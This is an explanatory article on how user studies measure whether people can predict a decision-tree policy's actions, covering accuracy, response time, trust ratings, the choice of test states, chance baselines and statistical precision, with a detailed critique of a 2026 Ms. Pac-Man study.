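# Measuring whether people can predict a decision tree's actions: accuracy, response time and trust ratings in user studies

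## What does a participant do in these experiments?

A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to an input. Each answer selects the next branch until the sequence reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Machine-learning researchers commonly treat trees as the standard example of interpretability, meaning that a person can follow how the input leads to the output, but they have often not checked whether people actually can. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) remarked in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that evaluation in the field rested largely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

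Participants see a decision tree and an input, and predict what the tree will output. Experimenters then compute prediction accuracy, the share of a participant's predictions that match the tree's actual outputs. They also record response time, from when a question appears to when the participant answers it, and ask participants how much they trust the tree. Experimenters developed many of these methods for trees that classify data, such as patients or loan applications. More recent experiments use trees that control an agent, a program that plays a game or drives a simulated car.

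### Trees that choose actions

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a decision tree as a directed graph without loops. Each decision node tests whether one feature of the input exceeds a threshold, and has one outgoing edge for "true" and one for "false". Exactly one edge leads into each node except the root, where reading starts, so there is only one route to any given leaf. The output is computed recursively. At a decision node, the test selects a child and the process repeats from there; at a leaf, it stops and returns the label.

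When a decision tree controls an agent, its labels are actions instead of the categories a classifier uses. The state is the situation the agent is in, usually written as a list of numbers, and the policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. A tree with a single action at every leaf is a deterministic policy, meaning the same state always produces the same action, so a question about what the agent will do in a given state can have one right answer.

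The best-performing policies are often neural networks, which have far too many parameters for anyone to follow by hand. Researchers can instead train a tree, called a surrogate, to imitate the network. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, ran each trained network through 1,000 complete plays of a game, recorded every state it visited and the action it took there, and fitted a tree to these pairs. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, also tried a variant in which the partly trained tree chooses the actions after the first round while the network continues to supply the correct ones, so the tree gets training examples from the states that its own mistakes lead to. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, this worked better than copying the network's behaviour once.

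The usual measure of how good the copy is goes by the name of fidelity: the share of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. Written out, with S for the set of states tested,

F = (1/|S|) · Σ 1{tree(s) = network(s)},

where the term in braces counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

Some trees in these experiments are not surrogates. Silva and colleagues trained theirs directly as a soft tree, which makes gradual rather than yes-or-no decisions, and then hardened it by keeping only the most heavily weighted feature at each node. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) drew on trees that online workers had written to specify how a vehicle should behave.

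### One path, traced by hand

Qian and colleagues give a worked example from LunarLander, a game in which the agent must land a small spacecraft gently between two flags. Eight numbers describe the state. The horizontal position is 0.017 and the height is 1.374. The horizontal velocity is 0.557 and the vertical velocity is −0.580. The craft's angle is −0.014 and its angular velocity is −0.050. The last two numbers record whether each leg touches the ground, and both are 0. The agent can do nothing or fire the left, main or right engine.

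The tree imitates a network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Starting at the root, the reader does this:

| Test at the node | Value in this state | Result | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical velocity at most −0.05? | −0.580 | true | left |
| Angular velocity at most 0.02? | −0.050 | true | left |
| Vertical velocity at most −0.1? | −0.580 | true | left, to a leaf |

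The leaf's label is action 2, fire the main engine, and giving that answer completes the task. The participant makes three comparisons, using two of the eight numbers, one of them twice. The only likely mistake is misordering negative decimals (−0.580 is smaller than −0.05). The answer makes sense in the game, since the craft is falling and the main engine slows the fall, but a reader who had never heard of the game could reach it by comparing numbers.

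Qian and colleagues cut the printed tree in this example to a depth of three so that it would fit legibly on the page. The surrogate whose performance they report is the full tree, which can continue testing below that depth. The example only illustrates the task, as participants in their experiment worked with a different tree, one for the game Ms. Pac-Man.

### Forward simulation and simulatability

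Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a task called forward simulation, in which participants get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The explanation may be the model itself, as with a decision tree, or a separate account of a model too complicated to show. Doshi-Velez and Kim list a related task, counterfactual simulation, in which participants see the output as well and say how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

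In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output, so the experimenter withholds it from them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) contrasts this with the other common kind of human–AI experiment, in which participants see the system's output along with an explanation and decide whether to follow it. Those experiments measure reliance, or how well person and machine perform jointly. The paper treats forward simulation as a behavioural stand-in for understanding, on the assumption that people who predict above chance, in a task where background knowledge doesn't help, must have learned something about the decision rule.

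Such a task is meant to test what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called simulatability. In the strictest sense, he wrote, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. He then explained this as being able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce a prediction. These two descriptions are nearly equivalent for a small linear formula, but they differ for a tree because, as Lipton noted, the number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of a path from root to leaf. He suggested that simulatability might therefore have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction.

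A decision tree that branches fully to depth three has seven tests and eight leaves, and each prediction takes three tests. At depth ten, it has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, and each prediction takes ten tests. A person can follow one path through the larger tree, though this is a bit tedious, but probably no one can take in the whole tree. Lipton concluded that trees are not intrinsically interpretable and that a deep one could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

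Kohler and colleagues apply an earlier distinction to policies, separating how hard it is to reproduce the computation of one action from how hard it is to read through the entire policy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) combines both in one definition, in which a model is simulatable if a human can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. The distinction matters for interpreting the experiments because a participant who correctly answers a single question about a tree has followed one computation, but the answer doesn't show whether the participant understands the other branches.

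Lipton's definition of simulatability did not include a test, and he conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability, and describes two measures that researchers had already used. The first is the distance between a person's estimate of a linear model's output and the real output. The second, which the paper used in its own survey, is the rate of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula. Tree experiments mostly resemble the second, since a tree's leaves hold separate labels and an answer is either right or wrong.

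### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, the model's intended users do their real task with it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the model's help, and the experimenter checks whether the diagnoses improve. A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, so researchers can recruit lay participants cheaply and in larger numbers. A functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants. The researcher computes some property of the model, such as its size, as a proxy for how well people would cope with it. Kohler and colleagues do this when they measure a policy's size in bytes and its running time in seconds.

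Asking people to predict a tree's action is a human-grounded evaluation, in which participants do a simplified task, such as predicting which engine a simulated lander will fire, instead of a real one. The results apply to real use only to the extent that real use depends on the same skill. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested this kind of task, called forward simulation, for cases where there is no specific end-task to test. They consider it an open problem how to choose simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one.

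Human-grounded studies don't have to involve prediction. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, 19 AI experts looked at four kinds of policy for the video game Pong and said which they thought was most interpretable. They were told that they didn't have to read the policies carefully, only to understand the principle of each. The study yields the experts' preferences but no accuracy score, because they made no predictions.

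### A session from start to finish

Most of these experiments run online and follow roughly the same order. Participants first get instructions that explain what the agent is for, what the features stand for and how to read the model. Researchers may also collect background information at this stage. Tambwekar and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for $4 each and asked about their education and their experience with computer science and video games. The researchers then showed them a one-minute video of a simulated car on a highway. For some participants the video ended with the car at the finish line, and for others it ended with a crash.

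A practice question may follow, so that nobody gets a scored question wrong by misunderstanding the layout. Each scored question then shows the model and a state, and the participant works out the action. Silva and colleagues used cart pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They gave participants five sample states for each model and asked them to trace the policy and predict what the agent would have done. Tambwekar and colleagues presented the state as an eight-second video of the car in traffic, so participants had to get the relevant facts from the video before they could apply any test in the tree. This is harder than comparing printed numbers, and it is a slightly different task.

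Participants usually choose their answers from a fixed list. Tambwekar and colleagues offered five options, including "none of the above". In the questionnaire for *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), ten people chose between two angles or left both unselected to mean "I don't know". Allowing "I don't know" is useful when there are only two options, because guessing would be right half the time.

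The experimenters time participants as they answer. Silva and colleagues report the time for each set of five questions, while Qian and colleagues report it for each question.

Participants give ratings last, or nearly last. The standard format is the Likert item, a statement or question that the participant answers on a short ordered scale, often of five or seven points. Silva and colleagues used a set of these items after each model to ask how interpretable and usable the participant had found it. Tambwekar and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with every prediction and ended with a longer survey on usability, ease of use, attitude, intention to use and trust. Qian and colleagues asked for one overall trust rating after four predictions.

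### Who sees which model

An experiment that compares a tree with another model can show both to the same people or show each to a different group. Silva and colleagues used the first approach, called a within-participant design, and gave all 15 participants all three of their models: a tree, a decision list (a tree in which one branch of every test leads straight to a leaf) and a neural network with its weights simplified so that people could do the calculations. The advantage is that each person serves as their own comparison. Someone who reads slowly will do so with every model, so their slowness cancels out when the models are compared, and a small group can be enough to detect an effect. The disadvantage is carry-over, where seeing one model affects how a participant does on the next. By the third model, participants have practised the task and may also be getting bored, so unless the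 order varies from person to person, the results for the last model will be partly due to its position.

Tambwekar and colleagues instead used a between-participant design. They randomly assigned each of 231 participants to one of four formats for the same kind of policy: a tree, a text description, a tidied-up text description, or a program made of if–else statements. Because each person sees only one format, what they learn from it can't affect their results on another. But people differ a great deal, and those differences affect the comparison between formats, so the experimenter needs many more participants. The four formats and two versions of the opening video made eight combinations, with about 29 people in each.

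The experiment also included a within-participant comparison, in which everyone made four predictions without an explanation and then the same four again with one. Some of any improvement might come from seeing the videos twice, but every group did so, so this shouldn't favour one explanation format over another.

### What counts as a right answer

A participant might read the LunarLander tree above and answer "fire the main engine". An experimenter could mark this answer against the tree's output, the action of the network that the tree imitates, or the best action in the game, and these can all differ.

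The surrogate tree sometimes chooses a different action from the network it imitates. For a LunarLander network trained with another algorithm, DQN, Qian and colleagues report that the tree chose the network's action in 78.0% of states. A participant who read that tree perfectly would score about 78% if the experimenter drew questions from the same mix of states and marked the answers against the network. The participant would lose the other 22 points because of the tree's errors.

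The best action may differ from both the tree's and the network's, because the network may play badly. In the same DQN comparison, a surrogate based on weighted sums of the features (logistic regression) matched the network in 73.0% of states, less often than the tree did, yet it collected 198.4% of the network's total reward while the tree collected 45.6%. A participant who knows the game could ignore the tree, pick the sensible move and be wrong about what the tree does.

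In the experiments described here, participants' answers are scored against the model they are shown. Qian and colleagues define accuracy as the proportion of answers that match the decision tree's outputs, and Silva and colleagues asked what the displayed policy would have done. This makes sense for testing whether people can read the tree. For Silva and colleagues, and for Tambwekar and colleagues, the tree was itself the agent's policy. When the tree is a surrogate for a separate network, the two can disagree, so a perfect score doesn't show how well participants could have predicted the network.

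## What did the 2026 Ms. Pac-Man experiment measure?

For *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to read one decision tree for one video game. Each person answered four questions about what the tree would do and then gave one trust rating. The study is small, but it measured accuracy, response time and trust together. The paper also lists the numbers used in each question, so readers can check what the task required and what the answers could show.

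### From the game to the tree

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, collecting pellets and fruit and avoiding ghosts. The agent chooses among nine actions. Qian and colleagues trained a network to play the game with PPO, the algorithm used in the LunarLander example. The network's input is a stack of four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels. An image encoder reduces this stack to 16 numbers, and the tree's tests apply to those numbers rather than to the images.

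The encoder learns the 16 numbers during training, and nobody decides what each one stands for. They are labeled only as features 1 to 16. One of them may relate to ghosts, but a reader couldn't tell that from its label.

The Ms. Pac-Man tree was built the same way as the LunarLander tree, from recorded states and actions. In the paper's example path, feature 13 is 6.81, above the root's threshold of 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, below 1.97, so the reader goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the reader goes left again and reaches a leaf labelled action 7. The network chose action 7 in 99.7% of the 76,141 training states that reach this leaf.

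The researchers also built other surrogates, including trees for networks trained with other algorithms, and formulas based on weighted sums of the features. They write that they chose the PPO tree for the human study because it has the clearest if–then rules and outperforms the network. In their discussion of the results, however, they write that the tree matches the network's return almost exactly.

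### What the participants did

Participants predicted the tree's output while looking at the tree, a task called forward simulation. An answer was correct if it matched the tree's actual output. Qian and colleagues credit this task to Kohler and colleagues, who evaluated policies with computed measures.

After the fourth question, participants rated their overall trust in the tree from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant that they would not rely on its decisions at all. A 2 meant that they had limited confidence and often found the decisions unreliable, and a 3 meant that they were undecided because the decisions made sense only some of the time. A 4 meant general but not absolute confidence, and a 5 meant that they would rely on the tree fully.

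The paper omits several details that affect the difficulty of the task: how participants were recruited, whether there was a practice question, which answers they could choose from, and whether they learned after each question if they had been right.

The results appear only in charts, which show the answers to each question, the time each question took, the trust ratings, and the participants' education and experience with reinforcement learning. The text doesn't state the accuracy, average time or average rating, so readers have no stated figure for comparing this tree with one from another experiment. It also gives no answer key or statistical test.

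### What the design can support

The experiment had no second model and no second group, so it would be hard to tell whether a hypothetical score of 90% correct was good. The same paper contains two obvious candidates for comparison, a linear formula and a logistic regression for the same network. Using the logistic regression requires working out a weighted sum for each action and picking the largest, which is surely slower by hand than following three branches. But nobody tested this, and a response time for the tree alone can't show how much time the tree saves.

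A group that saw the states without the tree would also have helped, by showing how often people guess correctly. With nine actions, a random guess is right one time in nine, but the PPO tree seems to output only four of them (0, 6, 7 and 8). A participant who looked at the leaves and picked one of those four at random would be right about one time in four.

In an extreme case of the same problem, a Ms. Pac-Man network trained with A2C, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, took action 8 in every recorded state, so its surrogate tree is a single leaf. Participants shown that tree would all score 100% without making any comparison. The authors recognise that this network can't be used to judge the quality of their surrogates, and it couldn't be used to measure human comprehension either.

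The drawing of the tree may also have offered a shortcut. In the printed version, each internal node shows the most common action among the training states that pass through it, and the node's colour encodes the same action. If participants saw this version, they could have stopped after the first or second test and answered with the action shown at the node they had reached. That answer would count as correct whenever the leaf at the end of the full path had the same label.

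Four questions can reach at most half of the leaves of even a full depth-three tree, which has only eight. Each participant can score only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Testing 50 participants instead of 10 gives a better estimate of how people do on these four questions, but it adds no information about the branches the questions don't cover.

There is also some doubt about which tree the accuracy score refers to. As with LunarLander, the printed Ms. Pac-Man tree is a cut-down version of the one whose performance the authors report. They write that they based the four questions on the printed tree. If participants worked with that tree, the experiment tested whether people could read the short tree, while the performance results describe the larger one. A single path through the full tree might be longer but just as easy to follow, but this experiment doesn't test that.

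### Features without names

The features in the Ms. Pac-Man tree are anonymous, so a correct answer means something different than it did for LunarLander, where the answer made sense in the game. In the Ms. Pac-Man tree, a reader compares feature 13 with 0.81 and ends at "action 7", with no direction given for it in the worked example. A skilled player therefore has no advantage over someone who has never seen the game.

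An experimenter who only wants to know whether people can follow branches might choose anonymous features. But participants then can't learn anything about how the agent plays, and could answer all four questions correctly without knowing whether it runs from ghosts.

Qian and colleagues wrote a prompt for a language model to explain the tree's decisions in plain words, including a reason in terms of the game. For the traced path, the explanation they print is that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs, and that the leaf's high purity makes this a high-certainty case. The explanation restates the three tests, and the model could have done little else because the inputs have no names.

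The paper lists this loss of meaning as a limitation and describes a plan to derive recognisable features using models that handle both images and text. It also presents the physical meaning of the LunarLander features as a key advantage of that game, but the human study used only Ms. Pac-Man.

### The questions and the printed tree do not match

The appendix on the human study names the printed PPO tree as the basis for the four questions. Each question gives values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree's first test is on feature 13, which has no value in any question. A participant who had only the listed values could not get past the root.

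Question 4 lists feature 4 as 0.000, which suggests that not every feature with a value of zero was left out.

The listed values also don't match the thresholds in size. All but one of the twelve values lie between about 765 and 24,553, while the thresholds on the traced path are 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08. The linear formula in the same paper, fitted to the same network, gives a rough check. Its rounded result should be an action number from 0 to 8. For the paper's own worked example, it gives 6.76, which rounds to action 7. With the values from Question 1, and zero for every unlisted feature, it gives about −9,967.

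An earlier surrogate tree for a PPO network playing Ms. Pac-Man does use these features. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made it by a different method in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. They calculated how much each of the 16 features contributed to the network's choice in each state. They then sorted the states into nine clusters by these contributions and looked for a state on the border between each pair of clusters. Nine clusters make 36 pairs, so they fitted the tree to only 36 states, each labelled with the network's action.

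Their worked example tests feature 12 against 14,173.283, then feature 4 against 2,304.729, then feature 2 against 6,694.608. If all three values are at or below the threshold, the tree chooses action 7. The four questions from *ReShap* take these routes through the 2025 tree:

| Question | Feature 12 | Feature 4 | Feature 2 | Route in the 2025 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,111.683 | 2,007.798 | 6,909.615 | right at the root |
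| 2 | 6,892.513 | 765.015 | 6,187.522 | left, left, left, to action 7 |
| 3 | 24,553.357 | 1,093.875 | 4,254.228 | right at the root |
| 4 | 21,856.025 | 0.000 | 8,804.404 | right at the root |

A reader can trace Question 2 to an answer, but the other three questions take the right branch at the root, which the worked example doesn't follow. Qian and colleagues printed ten of the 36 training states in 2025. The network's action was 6 in all seven states with feature 12 above the root's threshold, and 7 in all three below it. Ten states are too few to be sure, but Questions 1, 3 and 4 may well have the same answer on this tree. If so, a participant who answered "action 6" every time would score 75%.

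The two papers describe the human study in nearly the same words, with the same three measures, four trials and five-point scale. The 2025 study had 30 participants, all with previous training in reinforcement learning. *ReShap* has 50 and doesn't mention requiring such training, though it charts their experience. In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues don't cite the earlier paper or say whether the 50 participants include the first 30.

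*ReShap* doesn't explain the mismatch between its questions and its tree. The printed questions can't be answered using the printed tree, so an outsider can't check the scoring. Working out the correct answers, or even how many comparisons each question required, would take the tree that participants actually used.

### The ratings of gameplay clips

The methods section of *ReShap* describes a second task, trust calibration. Participants were to watch pairs of gameplay clips, one with the original network playing and one with the surrogate, and rate on a five-point scale how much they trusted each agent's decisions. Qian and colleagues report no results for this task. Their account of the study as run includes only the single rating of the tree after the four questions, and the results appendix has one chart of trust ratings.

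Another appendix contains what the authors call the gameplay clips used in the human study. The examples show PPO agents playing Ms. Pac-Man and a second game, RoadRunner, although the authors write that they restricted the study to Ms. Pac-Man. They don't explain how they used the clips.

Ratings of paired clips would have supplied the comparison that the rest of the study lacks, since every participant would have judged both the network and its surrogate tree. But they would have shown little about how well people read a tree, because viewers see in a clip how well an agent plays. The tree earns almost the same return as the network in Ms. Pac-Man, so similar ratings could mean only that the two play about equally well.

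The remaining rating also can't measure calibrated trust, despite the task's name. Calibrated trust is high where a model is reliable and low where it is not, so measuring it requires cases of both kinds, but participants gave only one rating to one tree. Nothing in the description suggests that they saw how well the tree played or how often it chose a different action from the network, so they had little basis for judging its reliability. One participant might have chosen 4 because the tree was easy to follow, and another 2 because "feature 12" meant nothing to them.

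### What the authors claim

The earlier paper makes stronger claims about people. In its 2025 abstract, Qian and colleagues wrote that their approach was "substantially improving transparency and human understanding of agent behavior". Showing an improvement requires a comparison, but participants in the study they describe predicted the actions of one tree, with no other model to compare it with.

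The abstract of *ReShap* mentions the human study but gives results only for the performance of the different surrogates. But in the conclusion, Qian and colleagues write that their method performs comparably to the original networks "while preserving human comprehensibility and trust".

It isn't clear what the method preserves here. People supposedly can't understand the network, so it had no comprehensibility to preserve. Trust in the network could have served as a baseline, but the clip ratings that would have measured it are missing. The design could partly support a more modest claim, that people can work out this tree's output for a given state. That would require the accuracy figures, an answer key that fits the tree, and an estimate of how often people would be right by guessing.

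The paper acknowledges that the study was narrow, covering only one game and one interpretable policy. Its plans for future work include a study comparing several kinds of interpretable model on comprehension and trust.

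## Which states are shown, and how is a prediction scored?

Qian and colleagues call their four Ms. Pac-Man states "representative" but don't explain how they picked them. This matters because the choice of states alone can greatly change an accuracy score.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, show with computer programs how much a score can depend on which states are tested. The programs received a summary of an agent's behaviour, made up of sample states with the agent's action in each, and predicted its actions in other states. In a simulated HIV-treatment task, one program was right in 76% of all the states outside the summary. With the same summary, it was right in only 33% of the nine states later used to test people. The researchers had chosen those nine partly to separate programs that suited the summary from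 programs that didn't, so the drop was not accidental. But anyone who saw only the 33% would think the program had learned very little.

### Three ways to choose the states

One method is to record the agent as it runs and draw questions at random from the states it visited. The score then estimates how often a participant could predict the agent in ordinary use. A drawback is that agents repeat the same behavior, so many of the questions can be alike.

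In an invented example, a decision tree with eight leaves drives a simulated car. Four leaves are labelled "keep lane", two "move left" and two "move right". The car keeps its lane in 90% of the states it visits, moves left in 6% and moves right in 4%. If the questions are drawn from visited states, a participant who always answers "keep lane" without looking at the tree will score about 90%. A participant who traces every path but gets one question in seven wrong will score about 86%, and so look worse. With only four questions, the first participant has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of a perfect score.

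Real policies can favor one action even more heavily than this. Qian and colleagues trained a RoadRunner network that took the same action in all 278,159 recorded states, in addition to the Ms. Pac-Man network that always took action 8.

A study can instead ask the same number of questions about each action or each leaf. Lage and colleagues chose their nine states so that each action came up equally often. In their second task, a grid that the agent had to cross, they also left out states where two or more actions were equally good, so that each question had a single right answer. Balancing questions by leaf suits a tree better because it tests every branch, but the invented driving tree would then need at least eight questions.

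When the test states are spread evenly across the leaves, a leaf reached rarely counts as much as one reached often, so the raw score doesn't estimate accuracy in ordinary use. To estimate that, the experimenter can multiply the accuracy at each leaf by the share of visited states that reach it, then add up the results.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, set unusually explicit rules for choosing states in an experiment with decision trees. Their agent moved around a maze of 20 by 20 squares. They excluded states on the maze's edge, where participants might be unsure what the policy meant. They also required each state's path to come within one test of the tree's maximum depth, so that nobody could answer a question about a large tree after two comparisons. This makes the questions within a condition about equally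 long, but any short branches went untested, so the reported accuracy applies only to the longer paths.

The third method is to look for states where a sensible guess differs from the tree's action. These states best test whether participants read the tree, because a participant who ignores it will get them wrong.

An experiment that didn't use a decision tree shows how much prediction accuracy can vary between states. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) had 124 people with no training in AI watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent's tank would attack, and a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the participants who never saw any explanation were right. At another, 77% of all participants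 were wrong. Many of them expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city, but this agent ignored enemy tanks whenever there was another enemy to attack. Accuracy at that decision was below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that people were applying a reasonable theory of the game that the agent didn't follow.

To find such states, the experimenter has to know what people would guess, which probably means running a pilot without the tree. Existing methods for picking "important" states don't measure what people would guess. Researchers who summarise policies often look for states where the agent's best and worst actions differ greatly in expected reward, or measure how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) objects that these methods ignore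 what the viewer already believes. Braking in front of a wall is very important for a driving agent, but it makes a poor test question because everyone would predict it.

Scores on surprising states alone are a poor measure of how predictable the agent usually is. A study can avoid choosing between surprising and ordinary states by including both and scoring each kind separately.

### What a participant could score by guessing

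With N participants who each answer Q questions, prediction accuracy is

A = (1/(N·Q)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{answerᵢⱼ = tree(sⱼ)},

where answerᵢⱼ is participant i's answer to question j, sⱼ is the state in that question, and the braces count matches as in the fidelity formula. To interpret A, one needs the chance level, meaning the accuracy a participant would reach without using the tree. Its value depends on how the participant guesses.

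Someone who picks at random from K options is right with probability 1/K. Papers usually report this figure, which depends on the answer list as much as on the agent. RoadRunner has 18 actions, so a random guess is right 5.6% of the time. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggest offering only a subset when there are too many actions to list. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and guessing well is easier still if the three wrong options are implausible.

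A participant who always predicts the most common action will have an accuracy equal to that action's share of the questions. Participants don't need to know this share in advance. They may notice that half the leaves have the same label, or work out which action is most common from feedback, which Narayanan and colleagues gave after every answer.

The highest of the three is often the score of someone who knows the game or the road and predicts what a competent agent would do. This score can't be calculated from a formula, so the experimenter has to measure it or design the task so that prior knowledge helps little. Lage and colleagues left Pac-Man out of their human study because people would bring expectations to it, and in the HIV task they disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood measurements. Participants then averaged between 33% and 45%, depending on the summary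 they saw, compared with 25% for random guessing. These scores are low, but little besides the summary could have produced them.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured how accurately participants could predict classifiers' outputs before seeing any explanations. The classifiers predicted whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. After studying 16 examples of the model's predictions, participants averaged 63% on the reviews and 71% on the incomes. Comparing scores after the explanations with 50% would therefore have overstated the explanations' effect by up to 21 percentage points.

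They also used equal numbers of cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that participants would gain nothing by simply giving the true answer. For a game-playing tree, this would mean including as many states where it makes an odd move as states where it makes a sensible one. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) describes a simpler precaution: reminding participants several times to predict the model's answer and not apply their own criteria. However, reminders can't stop participants from guessing the sensible answer when they are stuck.

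The driving tree shows how the choice of states and the style of guessing interact. Suppose an experienced driver who never looks at the tree would name its action in 95% of the states where it keeps its lane, 60% of those where it moves left and 30% of those where it moves right, and that these rates are the same at every leaf with a given label. Then the expected scores without the tree are:

| How the experimenter draws the states | Random guess | Always "keep lane" | Driving sense |
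|---|---|---|---|
| As often as the car visits them | 33% | 90% | 90% |
| Evenly over the eight leaves | 33% | 50% | 70% |
| Evenly over the three actions | 33% | 33% | 62% |
| Only visited states where driving sense fails | 33% | 46% | 0% |

These numbers are invented, but other numbers can show the same pattern. The random-guess figure is the same in every row, so a paper that reports only that figure hides the effect of state selection. A score of 85% would be misleading as evidence that people can read the tree in the first row, but strong evidence in the last.

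One way to make scores comparable is to compute (A − c)/(1 − c), where A is the participant's accuracy and c is the highest plausible chance level. The result is 0 for a participant who scores at chance and 1 for one who predicts every action correctly. With c at 90%, an accuracy of 95% becomes 0.5.

### How precise is a score of 80%?

Here is an illustrative calculation, with the same numbers of people and questions as the Ms. Pac-Man study but a made-up result. Fifty people answer four questions each, and 80% of the 200 answers are right. If all the answers are independent, the standard error is

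√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028,

and the usual 95% margin, 1.96 times that, is about 5.5 points either way.

But answers by the same person aren't independent. Someone who has misunderstood which branch means "true" will probably get several questions wrong. If any two answers by one person correlate at 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9, and the margin widens to about 7.6 points. The 200 answers then carry as much information as about 105 independent ones.

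The correction can be much larger in practice. Hase and Bansal report a margin of about 7 points for the 63% average on film reviews, from a table that counts 1,144 answers. Treating those answers as independent would give 3 or 4 points, depending on whether the count covers one round of predictions or two. They calculated the margin by bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the data to see how much the result varies. Redrawing single answers would also have produced the smaller margin, so they presumably redrew whole participants or whole questions.

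Both margins in the illustration describe how well other people would do on the same four questions. They don't account for the possibility that other questions are harder. Suppose the 80% is the average of 95%, 90%, 85% and 50% on the four states. If the experimenter drew those states at random and wants to know the accuracy over all states, the sample size is four. The standard deviation of the four figures is about 20 points, which gives a standard error of about 10. With so few values, the 95% margin is 3.18 standard errors instead of 1.96, or about 32 points. The upper end of that interval is above 100%, a sign that four questions are too few for the formula to work well. Recruiting 5,000 people would make the four percentages almost exact but would not reduce this margin.

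With the same 50 people, it would be better to prepare 40 states and show each person a different set of four. Each state would get only five answers, so the figure for any single state would be rough, but the average would cover 40 states instead of four, and the study would take each person no longer.

Statisticians usually handle both sources of variation with a regression that has an effect for each participant and an effect for each question. For right-or-wrong answers, it takes the form

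log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = μ + β·xᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ.

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that participant i answers question j correctly, and the left-hand side converts it to a scale without upper or lower limits. On the right, μ is the overall level. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the participant saw, say, a tree and 0 if they saw a text, so β is the advantage of the tree. The term uᵢ is higher for people who are good at the task, and vⱼ is higher for easy questions. The model treats the u's and the v's as random draws from two bell curves, and estimates how wide each curve is. A wider curve for questions means that results could differ more on new questions, which makes μ more uncertain. With four questions, the model estimates that width from only four values, so it can show this uncertainty but can't reduce it.

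If everyone answers the same questions, β is safer than μ, because a hard question is hard for both groups and its difficulty cancels out. This works only if the format helps about equally on every question, and in Anderson and colleagues' experiment it didn't. They gave some participants heat maps of what the agent was attending to, some a bar chart of the rewards it expected, some both and some neither. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. At decisions 4 and 7, the two groups with bar charts did best. A study using only three or four of these questions could have found almost any ranking of the groups, depending on which it used. The researchers concluded that pooling such different situations would have cancelled out the effects. A regression can include a term that lets β vary between questions, but estimating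 that term also takes more than a handful of questions.

Tambwekar and colleagues totaled each participant's results over the four predictions and regressed the totals on explanation format, opening video and background characteristics. Using one total per person accounts for the correlation between that person's answers. The regression has no term for the question, so the results are most secure for the four clips of highway driving used in the study.

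### Weighting answers by confidence

The same experiment scored predictions in an unusual way. Tambwekar and colleagues combined the four predictions made without an explanation (phase 1), the same four made with one (phase 2) and the confidence ratings in one number:

score = Σ c₂ₙ·δ₂ₙ − Σ c₁ₙ·δ₁ₙ,

with both sums running over the four questions. The confidence c takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each phase therefore contributes between −4 and 4, and the score lies between −8 and 8.

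There is a case for this scoring because four answers alone give very coarse results, and confidence separates participants who worked out the answer from those who guessed correctly. The subtraction also removes whatever the participant could already predict from the video.

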